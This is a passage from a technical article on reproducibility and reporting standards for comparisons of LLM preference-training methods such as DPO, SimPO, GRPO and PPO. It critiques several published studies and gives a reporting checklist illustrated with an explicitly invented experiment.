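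The spread of scores across seeds also leaves out the uncertainty due to the choice of test questions, because all the runs answer the same ones. With 1,319 questions and an accuracy near 50 per cent, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, almost twice DPO's variation between seeds.

Variation between seeds depends on the task, so a team can't borrow an estimate from another benchmark. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on a range of language tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the variance was 12.83, which is a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On QQP, a much larger dataset of paired questions, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points. No seed, including the popular 42, was best across the tasks.

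With few runs, listing every score is most informative, along with the number of seeds and what the seed changed. If a team compares two methods using the same seeds and data order, it can also subtract the scores seed by seed, which removes any variation the methods share. The final mean should come from retraining the chosen settings with new seeds. It should exclude runs from the hyperparameter search because selection biases their scores.

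If a team has compute for only a few extra runs, it should divide them between its own method and the strongest baseline. Running five seeds for the new method and one for the baseline would leave the baseline's score, and therefore the margin between the two methods, uncertain.

### Repeatable numbers and robust findings

A fixed seed and deterministic kernels help find faults, because any change in the output must then come from a change in the code or settings. They do not show that a finding would hold with a different data order. In the original OXRL runs, DPO scored exactly 51.18 each time, but its average with new data orders was two points lower.

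A finding can also be robust even when its exact numbers do not repeat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model with five seeds and measured how often its answers were harmful. After four epochs on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the seeds. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful than their base models in every case.

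## Large comparisons of preference-learning methods under shared settings

A paper that introduces a training method usually tests it against a few older ones. Some researchers have instead run many methods in one codebase from the same starting models, so differences in software or starting model can't explain the results. The training settings still have to suit every method. Li's OXRL study from March 2026 used nearly the same settings for all methods, while a Google team ran a small search over settings for each method in 2025. A 2024 study separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the data and the reward model.

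### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

Li trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The project took about 240 runs and 235 H100 GPU-hours. Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, an effective batch size of 8 and a limit of 512 tokens for mathematics. Li fully fine-tuned the three smaller models and used LoRA at rank 16 for the largest.

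SFT trained on the dataset's own solutions, the preference methods on pairs of responses written by the model, and the online methods on newly sampled responses. The loss can therefore account for a gap between DPO and IPO, but any gap between SFT and DPO also reflects the difference in data.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. SGRPO is OXRL's version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
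|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO ranked last among the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion and attributes it to model size.

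### Whether model size caused the reversal

The scores in the table use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Li also reports flexible extraction, which takes the last number in the response. The 1.5-billion-parameter scores below come from the original runs, before Li fixed the seed bug.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
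| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With flexible extraction, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five. SFT falls from first to last under both extraction rules, but the other half of the reversal does not hold under flexible extraction. Li credits SimPO's strict score to unusually well-formatted answers. But a strict score can exceed the flexible one only if some responses give the right answer in the right format and then add another number. That is hardly a strength, and at least 4.9 per cent of SimPO's responses must have done it.

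At 3 billion parameters, whether SFT appears to help or hurt depends on the scoring rule. Before SFT, the model scored 10.7 per cent under strict matching and 62.9 per cent under flexible extraction. SFT raised the strict score by more than 7 points and lowered the flexible score by almost 19.

In the main comparison, Li used LoRA only at 7 billion parameters. To test whether this could explain the reversal, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA and got nearly the same strict scores as with full fine-tuning. However, these scores mostly measure formatting, and two of the three are suspiciously identical. SFT scored 18.04 and SimPO scored 6.90 both with LoRA and in the original full fine-tuning runs. The LoRA setting may never have taken effect, or some results may come from the same run.

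Full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters would have been the direct test. Li describes it as infeasible on the available hardware, but the configuration lists eight 80 GB H100s and software that can shard a model across them. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model would need about 15 GB per GPU before activations.

The learning rate may also explain SFT's poor result. In the study of LoRA variants by He, Ye and colleagues, standard LoRA scored more than 20 points lower on GSM8K at a rate of $10^{-6}$ than at $10^{-4}$. Li also used $10^{-6}$ for LoRA, and SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. The preference methods gained 4 to 10 points at that rate, however, so it was not too low for every method. Trying four learning rates for SFT would have taken about 22 GPU-hours.

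### SimPO outside its published range

Li's gamma of 0.5 for SimPO is within the range that Meng and colleagues searched, 0.3 to 1.6, but Li's beta of 0.1 is 20 to 25 times smaller than the values they tried. Li's ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is therefore 5. Others have stayed close to the published values. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025), for example, uses a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 1.0, citing a recommended ratio of about 0.5.

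SimPO has come much closer to DPO with more usual settings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with both methods on the same kind of preference data. The SimPO search covered betas from 2 to 10, with $\gamma/\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.5. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks and DPO 63.4. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 81.8 and DPO 83.4, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with 10.4 points in Li's experiment at 1.5 billion parameters.

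The unusual beta may not explain the whole deficit. In Meng and colleagues' tuned runs, SimPO scored 0.5 points above DPO on GSM8K with the Mistral base model but 5.1 points below DPO with the instruction-tuned model. However, they trained on chat data, while Li trained on the mathematics problems themselves.

Li could have settled the matter by running the full SimPO grid that Meng and colleagues searched, which had two betas, six gammas and four learning rates. A SimPO run at 1.5 billion parameters took 14 minutes, so all 48 runs would have taken about 11 GPU-hours and cost $34 at Li's prices, before evaluation.

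### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also trained 20 preference losses, including DPO itself, on the 1.5-billion model with five seeds each, and compared each of the other 19 with DPO using a t-test. Because making 19 comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to give 0.0026. These are seven of the 20 results.

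| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.945 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li says the variants used their published default settings, but SimPO scored almost the same here as in the main comparison (38.67), so it probably used the same beta of 0.1.

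Li concludes from these results that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, worth about one point, but the data do not support this. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an uncorrected 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 6.9 points. The corrected interval runs from about −2 to +10, which includes both zero and gains that any practitioner would want. Even the hinge loss, which scored almost the same as DPO, could be as much as 3.3 points worse or 3.5 points better. To show that two losses are equivalent, Li would have needed to choose a margin in advance, say one point, and collect enough runs for the whole interval to fall within it.

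ORPO and DPOP are also similar in how they treat the chosen response. ORPO includes an SFT term for it, and DPOP, according to OXRL's documentation, prevents its probability from falling. Meng and colleagues had found that ORPO scored highest on GSM8K among the methods they trained from the Mistral base model, and they suggested that its SFT term was the reason. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, but a new experiment could test it directly.

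### What five seeds can detect

Li states that five seeds give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one point, or an effect size of 0.8. The effect size $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the runs. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27, one point is a much smaller effect:

$$d=\frac{1.0}{2.27}\approx0.44$$

For two groups of $n$ runs each, the true difference is $d\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors from zero. With $d = 0.44$ and $n = 5$, this is $0.44\sqrt{5/2}\approx0.70$. The observed difference must reach about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at 0.05, and about 4.3 at 0.0026. If both losses vary as much as DPO did, the chances of detection are as follows.

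| Threshold | Chance of detecting one point | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 10% | 4.6 points |
| 0.0026 | under 1% | 7.8 points |

Even an effect size of 0.8 would be detected only about 20 per cent of the time at the ordinary threshold. Detecting one point with 80 per cent probability would take about 80 seeds per loss, or more than 150 with the correction. Since training a seed took 14 to 27 minutes, running 80 seeds each for DPO and one competitor would take about 40 to 70 GPU-hours. Spending the same compute on two losses would have been more informative than running five seeds for each of 20.

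The standard deviations are doubtful. Because of the seed fault, 12 of the 20 losses had identical final values across seeds, yet none has a standard deviation in accuracy below 0.60. If the final weights of those 12 were also identical across seeds, the t-test treats repeated evaluations of one model as separate training runs.

Evaluation alone probably did not cause this much variation, because Li used greedy decoding. DPO's runs with the fault all had the same score in the main comparison, but its scores on the same model had a deviation of 2.27 in the variant study. Either the weights differed even though the final losses matched, or the two sets of runs differed in a way Li does not describe. Comparing checksums of the checkpoints would show whether the weights differed.

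Li's paper and OXRL's documentation also describe two of the losses differently. The paper describes ODPO as online DPO, while the documentation describes it as adding an offset to the preference margin. The paper describes RDPO as having a robust divergence penalty, while the documentation describes R-DPO as penalising length. Readers have to consult the code to find out which formula produced a score.

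### Recovering the number of updates

Li reports three epochs with "400 micro-batches per epoch" and a batch size of 8, listed in the configuration as 1 × 8 with gradient accumulation. The number of updates can be calculated from these figures in several ways.

| Interpretation | Updates in total | Examples per epoch | Fits the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-batches of 1, eight per update | 150 | 400 | Yes, taken literally |
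| "Micro-batch" used loosely for a full batch of 8 | 1,200 | 3,200 | Possible |
| Micro-batches of 8, eight per update | 150 | 3,200 | No, the effective batch size would be 64 |
| A full pass through the 7,473 problems | about 2,800 | 7,473 | No, 400 batches of 8 are too few |

Each offline run used one GPU, so the literal reading agrees with the usual formula for effective batch size, which DeepSpeed's documentation also gives. An early package page for OXRL defines the steps in an epoch as optimiser steps, which would favour 1,200 updates, but that definition applies only to online training. The two readings differ eightfold in the number of updates, and an "epoch" doesn't cover the whole dataset under either. With 150 updates, each epoch would have used about 5 per cent of the problems.

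SFT took 14 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters, 12 minutes at 3 billion and about 330 minutes at 7 billion. By the operation count, LoRA on the 7-billion model needs only about 1.6 times as much computation per token as full fine-tuning at 3 billion, so the 27-fold increase in time suggests that the 7-billion runs had more updates or ran in a much slower configuration. If they had more updates, longer training could also partly explain the reversal between sizes.

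### Small differences outside GSM8K

The trained 1.5-billion-parameter models hardly differed on other tests. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, five methods scored between 26.5 and 27.0 per cent. The average over three tests of general reasoning ranged from 59.0 to 59.5, compared with 59.3 before training. At 7 billion parameters, that average ranged from 68.4 to 69.1.

Li finds that the algorithms' scores span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, and concludes that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task. Without SimPO's low score, the GSM8K spread falls to 8.9 points. Li also reports a new ranking on MATH, with SimPO rising to second. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so this ranking is probably noise.

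The small spread is still evidence that a short training run on school mathematics did not damage the models' other abilities. But we can learn little from it about preference training on varied chat data, which is how most people use these methods.

### The cost of online training

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0, 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO. Li reports that it took about six times as long as SFT in wall-clock time. It also used two GPUs instead of one, so it took 12 times as many GPU-hours as SFT (2.8 against 0.23) and about eight times as many as DPO (0.33). At 0.5 billion parameters, it took 6.1 GPU-hours, roughly 90 times as many as SFT or DPO, and scored lower than both.

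Oddly, SGRPO took 183 minutes on the smaller model and only 84 on the larger one, perhaps because the number of steps or the length of the responses differed. Li's budget omits the generation of the preference pairs, which came from the model's own responses, so the comparison understates the compute DPO used.

These results do not necessarily apply to GRPO as published, because OXRL's developers say SGRPO makes some deliberate changes to improve stability. The other two online methods, GSPO and CISPO, scored much lower, at 39.6 and 5.2 per cent on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Li attributes this to the level at which they assign credit for a reward, but both scores come from checkpoints after one epoch, and CISPO's logs contained invalid values for the drift from the starting model. A score near zero from such a run is better evidence of a fault in the implementation or its settings than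 of a bad algorithm.

### A benchmark with a search for every method

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tuned each method separately instead of using one configuration for all of them. They ran more than 3,500 training runs at Google over 30,000 TPU-hours (TPUs are Google's AI chips). The number of algorithms is seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction and eighteen in the table of win rates.

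All methods started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained for the task. Spangher and colleagues used three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, with a Gemma reward model;
- the same summaries, with a reward based on word overlap and a length penalty;
- Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with a Gemma reward model.

For each algorithm, they searched three learning rates, three weights for the penalty on drifting from the SFT model, and up to three values of one algorithm-specific setting, for at most 27 combinations. They chose the settings after talking to the methods' original developers, which is unusually careful.

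A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model judged each tuned model's answers to 200 prompts against those of the SFT model. The table gives the win rates in per cent for some of the methods.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled responses. Spangher and colleagues list IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently among the best methods, although IPO's 51 per cent on dialogue doesn't fit that description well.

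The sample of 200 prompts is too small to rank the leading methods. It was chosen to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and is about large enough to distinguish a 60 per cent win rate from 50 per cent. But at a win rate of 69 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points either way, and the margin for the difference between two methods is about 9, so GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries could be due to chance. The ten-point gaps between DPO and PPO are more convincing, especially since they appear on both tasks.

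They also estimate that the judge is right only 70 per cent of the time. If its errors were random, a model that truly won a share $p$ of comparisons would appear to win $0.3+0.4p$ of them. A real ten-point gap between two methods would then shrink to four points, so the judge's errors may mask real differences as well as create false ones.

The reported settings also have gaps. Several of the best configurations use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not among the three values in the stated search. DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE all did best at $10^{-7}$, the lowest value, on every task, so a lower rate might have been better. The best "beta" for DPO on both summary tasks was 0. In the standard DPO loss, a beta of 0 makes the loss $\log 2$ for every pair regardless of the model's outputs, so the model could not learn. The setting must be a different coefficient, so readers cannot copy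 it into another library. Spangher and colleagues also withhold details of the TPUs for privacy reasons, so readers cannot convert the 30,000 hours into a cost.

Some high rewards came from models that had collapsed into repetition. In one published example, the model wrote the same word fragment over and over. Spangher and colleagues warn about this and advise readers to look at win rates along with rewards.

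### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared only two algorithms but also varied the data, the reward model and the prompts. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons about one time in sixteen, so this is moderate evidence that PPO has a small advantage.

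The choice of data mattered more. DPO's average score ranged from 56.7 to 61.0 across the four datasets of equal size. A larger reward model helped PPO mainly in mathematics. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised GSM8K accuracy from 53 to 58 per cent, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training with the larger reward model on prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy on that benchmark to 62 per cent.

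DPO and PPO used the same labelled pairs, but PPO also generated new responses and needed a reward model. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO needs considerably more compute, but they did not measure how much more. They took DPO's settings from earlier work after pilot experiments, but tried different strengths of PPO's KL penalty. The extra compute or the difference in tuning could explain some of PPO's 0.7-point lead.

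### Where the three studies agree

| | Li | Spangher and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen 2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B | Gemma 2B, trained for each task | Tülu 2 13B |
| Held equal | learning rate, batch size, beta for preference losses | reward model, approximate size of the search | labelled pairs |
| Tuned | nothing | three settings per algorithm | PPO's drift penalty |
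| DPO's training data | fixed pairs of the model's own responses | new pairs collected during training | fixed public datasets |
| Main result measured | accuracy on GSM8K | win rate against the SFT model | average of 11 benchmarks |
| Left out or unclear | number of updates | TPU model, meaning of some coefficients | compute |

All three studies found that methods that learn from freshly generated responses can perform very well. SGRPO led at 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline were near the top of Google's benchmark, and PPO slightly outperformed DPO on Tülu 2. In all three studies, rankings also depended on the task and the data. In Google's benchmark, IPO tied with DPO on summarization but was 18 points behind on dialogue, with the same software and the same size of hyperparameter search.

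The three studies disagree most clearly about PPO and DPO. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on Tülu 2 but about ten points lower in the study by Spangher and colleagues, though the scales differ. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different versions of DPO. Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training, so DPO learned from fresh responses, whereas on Tülu 2 only PPO did. Their reward model was also much smaller, with 2 billion parameters against 13 or 70 billion, and PPO depends on a good reward model. Comparing both versions of DPO with a single PPO setup could separate these causes, but none of the three studies did so.

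SimPO's move from last to first appears only in Li's runs, because neither Spangher and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues tested it. Those runs used one untuned beta, and SimPO's lead disappears under flexible extraction. KTO scored within 4 points of DPO at every size in Li's study but trailed it by 10 to 12 points in Google's benchmark. The published settings are not enough to identify the cause of this disagreement, because the two studies differ in data, model, tuning and measure, and DPO had fresh responses in only one of them.

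## What a complete account states

The published settings could not explain why KTO performed nearly as well as DPO in one large comparison and much worse in another. Machine learning conferences try to prevent such gaps in reporting with checklists that authors complete at submission. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects papers without its checklist before review and publishes the answers with each accepted paper.

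### The NeurIPS question on compute

Question 8 of the 2026 checklist is whether the paper gives enough information about computing resources to reproduce each experiment, namely the type of compute worker, its memory and the execution time. According to the guidelines, authors should state whether they used CPUs or GPUs, and whether these were in an internal cluster or from a cloud provider. They should give the compute for each run and estimate the total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

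Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and justify the answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS accepts a No if the reason is good, and generally doesn't treat a No as grounds for rejection. The meaning of N/A is less clear. The general instructions allow it when information is unavailable, but the guidelines for question 8 reserve it for papers without experiments.

A No answer about compute reporting can be more useful to readers than a Yes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answers No because the local cluster did not log resources, but adds that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in less than 24 hours. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) answers Yes, explaining that the resources were "rather small" because the work involved no training. This explanation gives no GPU model, memory or time.

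A good entry needs only a few sentences. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), a study of how well image and text models can be matched, lists eight RTX 3090 GPUs with 24 GB each. Each run used one GPU, less than 4 GB of memory and at most 30 minutes, and the total was about 100 GPU-hours. Readers can check that total from the number of runs. The 72 matching runs and 112 fine-tuning runs, at up to half an hour each, come to at most 92 GPU-hours, which leaves some time for measuring the models. The total covers only the reported experiments, so the compute used by any preliminary or failed runs is unknown.

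### What the checklist does not request

Other questions in the NeurIPS checklist cover hyperparameters and how the authors chose them, error bars, the versions of existing models and datasets, and the exact command and environment for running any released code. None mentions the chat template, the length limit, the effective batch size or the number of search trials for each method. These fall under "training details", but authors have to know that they matter. A team could answer Yes in good faith after writing "batch size 128, maximum length 2,048, learning rate tuned".

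Language-processing conferences have asked more specific questions. Their 2020 checklist, based on the work of Dodge and colleagues, included the bounds of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the criterion for choosing among them. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) found that fewer than half of submissions were marked Yes on the checklist item for the number of trials. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to several of these conferences, now uses a checklist that draws on this one and the NeurIPS checklist.

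### A reporting table, filled in for an invented experiment

All the adequate entries in the following table describe a single comparison of DPO and SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model, settings and measurements are invented.

Model and text processing:

| Item | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Heron-8B-SFT, commit 4c1e7ab, for both methods | "an 8B model" | Start from the same weights |
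| Reference model | DPO: frozen copy of the starting model; SimPO: none | "a reference model" | Compute the DPO loss |
| Tokeniser and template | Files from the same commit; one start token; end token counts in the loss | "standard formatting" | Produce the same token numbers |
| Data | 61,500 pairs, version 1.2; 1,000 dropped as too long, 500 held out, 60,000 used | "about 60k pairs" | Train on the same examples |

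Optimisation and batch:

| Item | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective batch size | 2 pairs × 16 accumulation steps × 4 GPUs = 128 pairs | "batch size 128" | Tell pairs from sequences, or adapt the run to other hardware |
| Length of training | 1 epoch, 469 updates | "trained until convergence" | Match the learning-rate schedule |
| Optimiser | AdamW, decay settings 0.9 and 0.999, no weight decay; 47 warm-up updates, then cosine decay to zero | "AdamW with warm-up" | Take steps of the same size |
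| Loss | DPO: summed log-probabilities, beta 0.021, learning rate 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. SimPO: averaged, beta 3.8, gamma 1.5, learning rate 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. Both: mean over pairs | "beta tuned for each method" | Repeat either run |

Dividing 60,000 pairs by the batch size of 128 gives 468.75, so one epoch takes 469 updates, and the last has only 96 pairs. The 120,000 sequences average 500 tokens each, which gives 60 million tokens per run and an average of 128,000 per full update. If a paper reported 938 updates for one epoch, readers would know that its batch size of 128 counted sequences, not pairs.

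Context budget:

| Item | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and rule | 2,048 tokens for prompt plus response, no separate prompt limit; pair dropped if either sequence is longer | "maximum length 2,048" | Know which text the model read |
| Text removed | 1,000 of 61,500 pairs (1.6%); none cut | "few examples affected" | Judge whether the limit favoured a method |
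| Evaluation limit | 4,096 new tokens; no model reached it in more than 6 of 805 answers | "default generation settings" | Rule out unfinished answers as the cause of a low score |

Search and seeds:

| Item | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both; DPO beta 0.005 to 0.2; SimPO beta 1 to 10, gamma/beta 0.1 to 0.8 | "we tuned all baselines" | See whether the best value lay at the edge |
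| Trials | 8 random trials per method, all scores published | "extensive search" | Estimate the score for a smaller search |
| Selection | Highest win rate on 500 held-out prompts; last checkpoint of each run | "best model" | Tell whether the test set influenced the choice |
| Seeds | 11, 12 and 13 for new final runs; they change only the data order; all six scores listed | "averaged over 3 runs" | Judge whether the margin exceeds the noise |

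Hardware, time and software:

| Item | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 H100s with 80 GB; peak 54 GB per GPU for DPO, 50 GB for SimPO | "trained on H100s" | Tell whether the run fits on other cards |
| Time per run | DPO 2.0 hours, 8.0 GPU-hours; SimPO 1.6 hours, 6.4 GPU-hours | "a few hours" | Plan a rerun |
| Total compute | 185.6 GPU-hours, including search, failed runs and evaluation | "43.2 GPU-hours" (final runs only) | Budget for a similar project |
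| Software | TRL 1.10.0, with the other versions in a published file; weights, optimiser and reference sharded; no CPU offloading; checkpointing on; 32-bit copy of the weights | "TRL and DeepSpeed" | Check for known faults |

The hardware entries are consistent with the usual memory and compute estimates. Full DPO needs 144 GB before activations, or 36 GB on each of four GPUs, and SimPO needs 4 GB less per GPU. With checkpointing, a DPO run takes about 4.8e18 operations and a SimPO run about 3.8e18. That ratio of 1.25 matches the ratio of their GPU-hours, 8.0 to 6.4. Both runs average about 167 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 17 per cent of the chip's peak, which is plausible for a sharded run.

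The total is made up as follows.

| Use | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO search | 8 × 8.0 | 64.0 |
| SimPO search | 8 × 6.4 | 51.2 |
| Final DPO runs | 3 × 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Final SimPO runs | 3 × 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Two pilot runs with the wrong chat template | 8.0 + 6.4 | 14.4 |
| DPO run that crashed after one hour | 4 × 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Evaluation of 22 models | 22 × 0.4 | 8.8 |
| Total | | 185.6 |

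The six final runs account for less than a quarter of the total. Someone who budgeted 43.2 GPU-hours for a similar project would run out during the first method's search.

### An audit of a published comparison

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly careful account to compare with this table. The paper proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO that uses the reference model differently. Suppose beta is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 in log-probability, and the trained model still favours it by 1. DPO counts this as a lead of 2 over the reference and reduces the pair's weight in the gradient to 0.12. HyPO treats a reference that favours the wrong response as neutral, so the weight stays at 0.73 and training continues to correct the mistake.

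Yuan, Yu and colleagues report that HyPO beat DPO and seven other methods on two chat benchmarks, starting from four models. The table lists what they state in the text and appendices about the main experiments.

| Group | Recoverable | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and text processing | Four named backbones; SFT data and settings | Revisions; chat template; which baselines are other people's checkpoints |
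| Optimisation and batch | Batch size 128, one epoch, AdamW's two decay settings, warm-up and learning-rate schedule | Micro-batch sizes; weight decay; the learning rate and beta chosen for each method |
| Context budget | 2,048 tokens in total, 1,800 for the prompt | Which end the software cut; how much text it removed |
| Search and seeds | Two learning rates and two betas per method; choice by validation loss | SimPO's target margin; seeds; variation between runs |
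| Hardware, time and software | Nodes with four 96 GB H100s; 7.1 and 7.2 hours for two runs; sharding and offloading | Library versions; total compute; failed runs |

Much of this reporting is better than usual. With about 61,000 pairs, a batch size of 128 gives about 477 updates, and the paper includes AdamW's $\beta_2$, which few fine-tuning papers report. The hardware varied from one to four GPUs, so Yuan, Yu and colleagues adjusted the micro-batch and the accumulation steps to keep the batch size at 128. This is sound for DPO and SimPO, whose losses don't depend on how the software divides a batch, but less safe for the SFT stage, where some library versions average the loss incorrectly.

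The length settings are incomplete because they don't state which end of an overlong sequence the software cuts. If it cuts the end, a prompt of 1,800 tokens leaves room for only 248 tokens of the response under a 2,048-token limit. Cutting the start would remove part of the prompt instead.

The most worrying omission is the version of DeepSpeed. The main runs used the first level of sharding, kept the optimiser's data in CPU memory and accumulated gradients. In affected versions, DeepSpeed's offloading fault discarded all but the first micro-batch of each update under that combination. With micro-batches of 4, an affected run would have learned from only 16 of every 128 pairs on four GPUs and only 4 on one GPU, so the batch size would have varied with the number of GPUs instead of staying constant.

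Some evidence suggests the effect was not large. Yuan, Yu and colleagues also ran some configurations without offloading, using the third level of sharding, and found that losses and win rates matched well. They report essentially identical performance on one or two GPUs. But they give no figures for either check. A version number would have let readers find out whether the fault was present.

The origin of the baselines is also unclear, because Yuan, Yu and colleagues used some checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues without saying which. On AlpacaEval 2 with the Mistral base model, they report length-controlled win rates of 22.6 per cent for DPO and 27.3 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 15.1 and 21.5. Better training or a change in evaluation could explain the higher scores. Any baselines that were released checkpoints also came from a different hyperparameter search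 and possibly different software.

For the models they did train, choosing settings by validation loss may have hurt the DPO baseline, because this rule tends to pick a beta of 0.1 over 0.01 even when 0.01 gives the better chat model.

The HyPO paper includes an ablation, a test that removes one part of the method at a time, so a reader can still separate the effects of the parts. On the Llama 3 base model, full HyPO scored 34.7 per cent and DPO scored 24.3. Full HyPO uses a reference model already trained with SimPO and adds a fixed margin of 10 that the trained model has to exceed. Without these two additions, HyPO scored 28.8, so less than half of its lead over DPO came from the central idea.

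The additions also affect the compute required. The 7.1 and 7.2 hours come from a comparison of DPO with the basic version, which needs practically the same compute. Training the SimPO reference first brings the total to about 75 per cent more operations than DPO alone, by the usual count. It is also unclear how many GPUs the timed runs used. If they used all four GPUs of a node, 7.2 hours equals 28.8 GPU-hours, but on a single GPU it would be 7.2 GPU-hours.

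### Files that complement the text

Yuan, Yu and colleagues released their code, which may fill some of these gaps. Different kinds of files help with different problems.

A configuration file records settings more exactly than prose, provided the team saves it after the software has filled in the defaults. Otherwise, the file will omit any setting the team never touched, such as the truncation side, and the default may change with the next library version. The file also can't show how many other configurations the team tried, or how the team processed the data beforehand.

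Training logs record what happened during the run. In the invented example, a reader could check in the logs that DPO's first loss was 0.693 and that the run stopped after 469 updates. An unusually low gradient norm could reveal an offloading fault that would not appear in the configuration or the paper.

Checkpoints let others repeat the evaluation without retraining the models. The six final models in the example take up 96 GB at 16 bits per weight. If an outside team obtains the same scores, the evaluation is probably sound, but the training could still contain a mistake.

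A container packages the code with its libraries, so that others can run the same versions years later. It does not include the GPU, so rounding may still differ. Such packaging is needed because published code often fails to run. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attempt to run the code from 601 computer science papers, which succeeded for only 48.3 per cent.

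There is some direct evidence that files matter more than polished descriptions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending up to 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data, but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone. The most common problem, in 12 cases, was an ambiguous description of the implementation. They could still reproduce results when the code was poorly documented, but often failed when the data was poorly specified.

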